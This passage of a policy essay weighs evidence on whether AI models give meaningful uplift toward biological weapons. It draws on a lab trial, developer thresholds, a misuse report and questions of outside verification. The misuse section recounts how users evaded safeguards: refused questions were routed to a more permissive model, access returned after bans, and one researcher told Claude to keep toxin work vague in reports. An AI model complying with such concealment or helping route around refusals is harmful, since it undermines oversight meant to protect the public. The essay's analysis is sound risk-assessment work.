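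The models had often given wrong advice, so practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it had appeared. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who avoided the first mistake were probably more careful in the laboratory too. But the finding weakens the argument some skeptics had drawn from the trial, that better models would change little because a lack of tacit knowledge had stopped nearly everyone. If bad advice stopped many of the participants, better models could change a lot.

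Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. They reasonably expect future trials to find more uplift, but they tested only the models' advice, not people following it. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

For those models, outsiders depend mainly on the developers' own assessments. Anthropic now separates two dangers. CB-1 is that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. The model could save even experts substantial time and was good at combining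 knowledge from different fields. Anthropic nevertheless considered the risk of catastrophe with safeguards in place "very low but not negligible".

Evidence about one of these dangers is of little use in judging the other. A model can explain a known procedure to a beginner by drawing on published work, but designing something new requires research that even experts find difficult. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its newest models.

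Amodei's forecast has therefore held up in part. Models had expert-level knowledge by the summer of 2025, and Anthropic's trials indicate that they could improve a novice's written plan. But he had warned that models might supply everything still missing, and the laboratory trial showed that they still gave a good deal of wrong advice at the start of the forecast period. By the end of that period, Anthropic thought one of its models had probably crossed the relevant threshold. No public trial has tested whether that model would let more people succeed in a laboratory, which is what the forecast was about.

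The absence of an attack would not resolve the question either, because the leading developers had built some safeguards by then. Even without safeguards, greater ability would lead to an attack only if someone wanted to carry one out.

### Scientists instead of novices

In September 2026, Anthropic published evidence of a different kind, taken from what its customers had actually done. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. All of the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm:

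- Researchers sought help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request.
- A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models confined this person to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged that most of the help was clerical.
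- A customer had Opus 5 write an entire grant application in about an hour, on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox disables immune defenses. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifier did not intervene.
- A researcher built a collection of animal venoms and a program for designing new molecules from them. The stated goal was new medicines, including painkillers, but the program could also have designed paralyzing agents.
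- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

Unlike the unskilled attacker Amodei had warned about, these people already had training and institutional affiliations, and some appeared to have access to the organisms they were discussing. Their work more closely resembled what Jason Matheny feared from hostile states, although ordinary vaccine research could look much the same.

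The cases therefore neither confirm nor refute the forecast about novices. They also don't show how common such work is, because Anthropic selected them as notable examples. Anthropic gave a better indication when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considered adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It treated the five cases as evidence that such researchers routinely evade its access controls, not that Claude was about to make a biological attack possible.

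The cases do provide unusual evidence about refusals. In the chikungunya case, the scientists used Claude through a platform whose operators built a system to send refused questions to a competitor's more permissive model. The operators regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's first bans. If one company's model refuses robustly, a determined expert may therefore switch to a weaker or less guarded one, but the refusal is still useful if that model helps less. In the two toxin cases, the classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons.

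### Can outsiders check the evidence?

The blogger 1a3orn objected in 2023 that nobody outside Anthropic could inspect its data, and the objection applies to much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026. Anthropic designed its planning trials, supplied the model and published the result. It withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries from its misuse report, so journalists cannot ask the scientists what they were doing. Readers have to rely on the company's account of what the conversations contained and its estimate of how much Claude helped.

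Anthropic also had interests at stake. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, noted that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn and that the report appeared two days after one of its researchers announced he was resigning over safety. The report concludes that companies should offer advanced biological help only through programs for trusted users, and Anthropic was introducing such a program that month.

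Anthropic replies that naming the scientists could expose them to harm when it had not established that they had done anything wrong, and that it shared findings with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The risk to the scientists is a good reason not to publish names, and officials may be able to check some of what the public can't. Anthropic also admits in the report that banned users came back, that its filters missed work it later found troubling, and that in one of the more alarming cases its model had mostly done clerical work. It had also published its small 2024 laboratory pilot, which found no benefit from Claude. Anthropic would have left these findings out if it had wanted only to exaggerate the danger.

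The laboratory trial is better evidence because its researchers registered their main measure in advance and published their methods. It was not fully independent of the industry, since one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers had founded and which had a seat on the advisory board that authorized publication. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and the main result supported neither a dramatic warning nor a claim that the models were useless.

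More trials of this kind are affordable. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, put the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another leading biology test. It suggested that AI companies could share the cost or that government safety institutes could run the trials. Time is a greater difficulty, since the first trial took four people more than a year. Its results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then the models it had tested were from an earlier generation.
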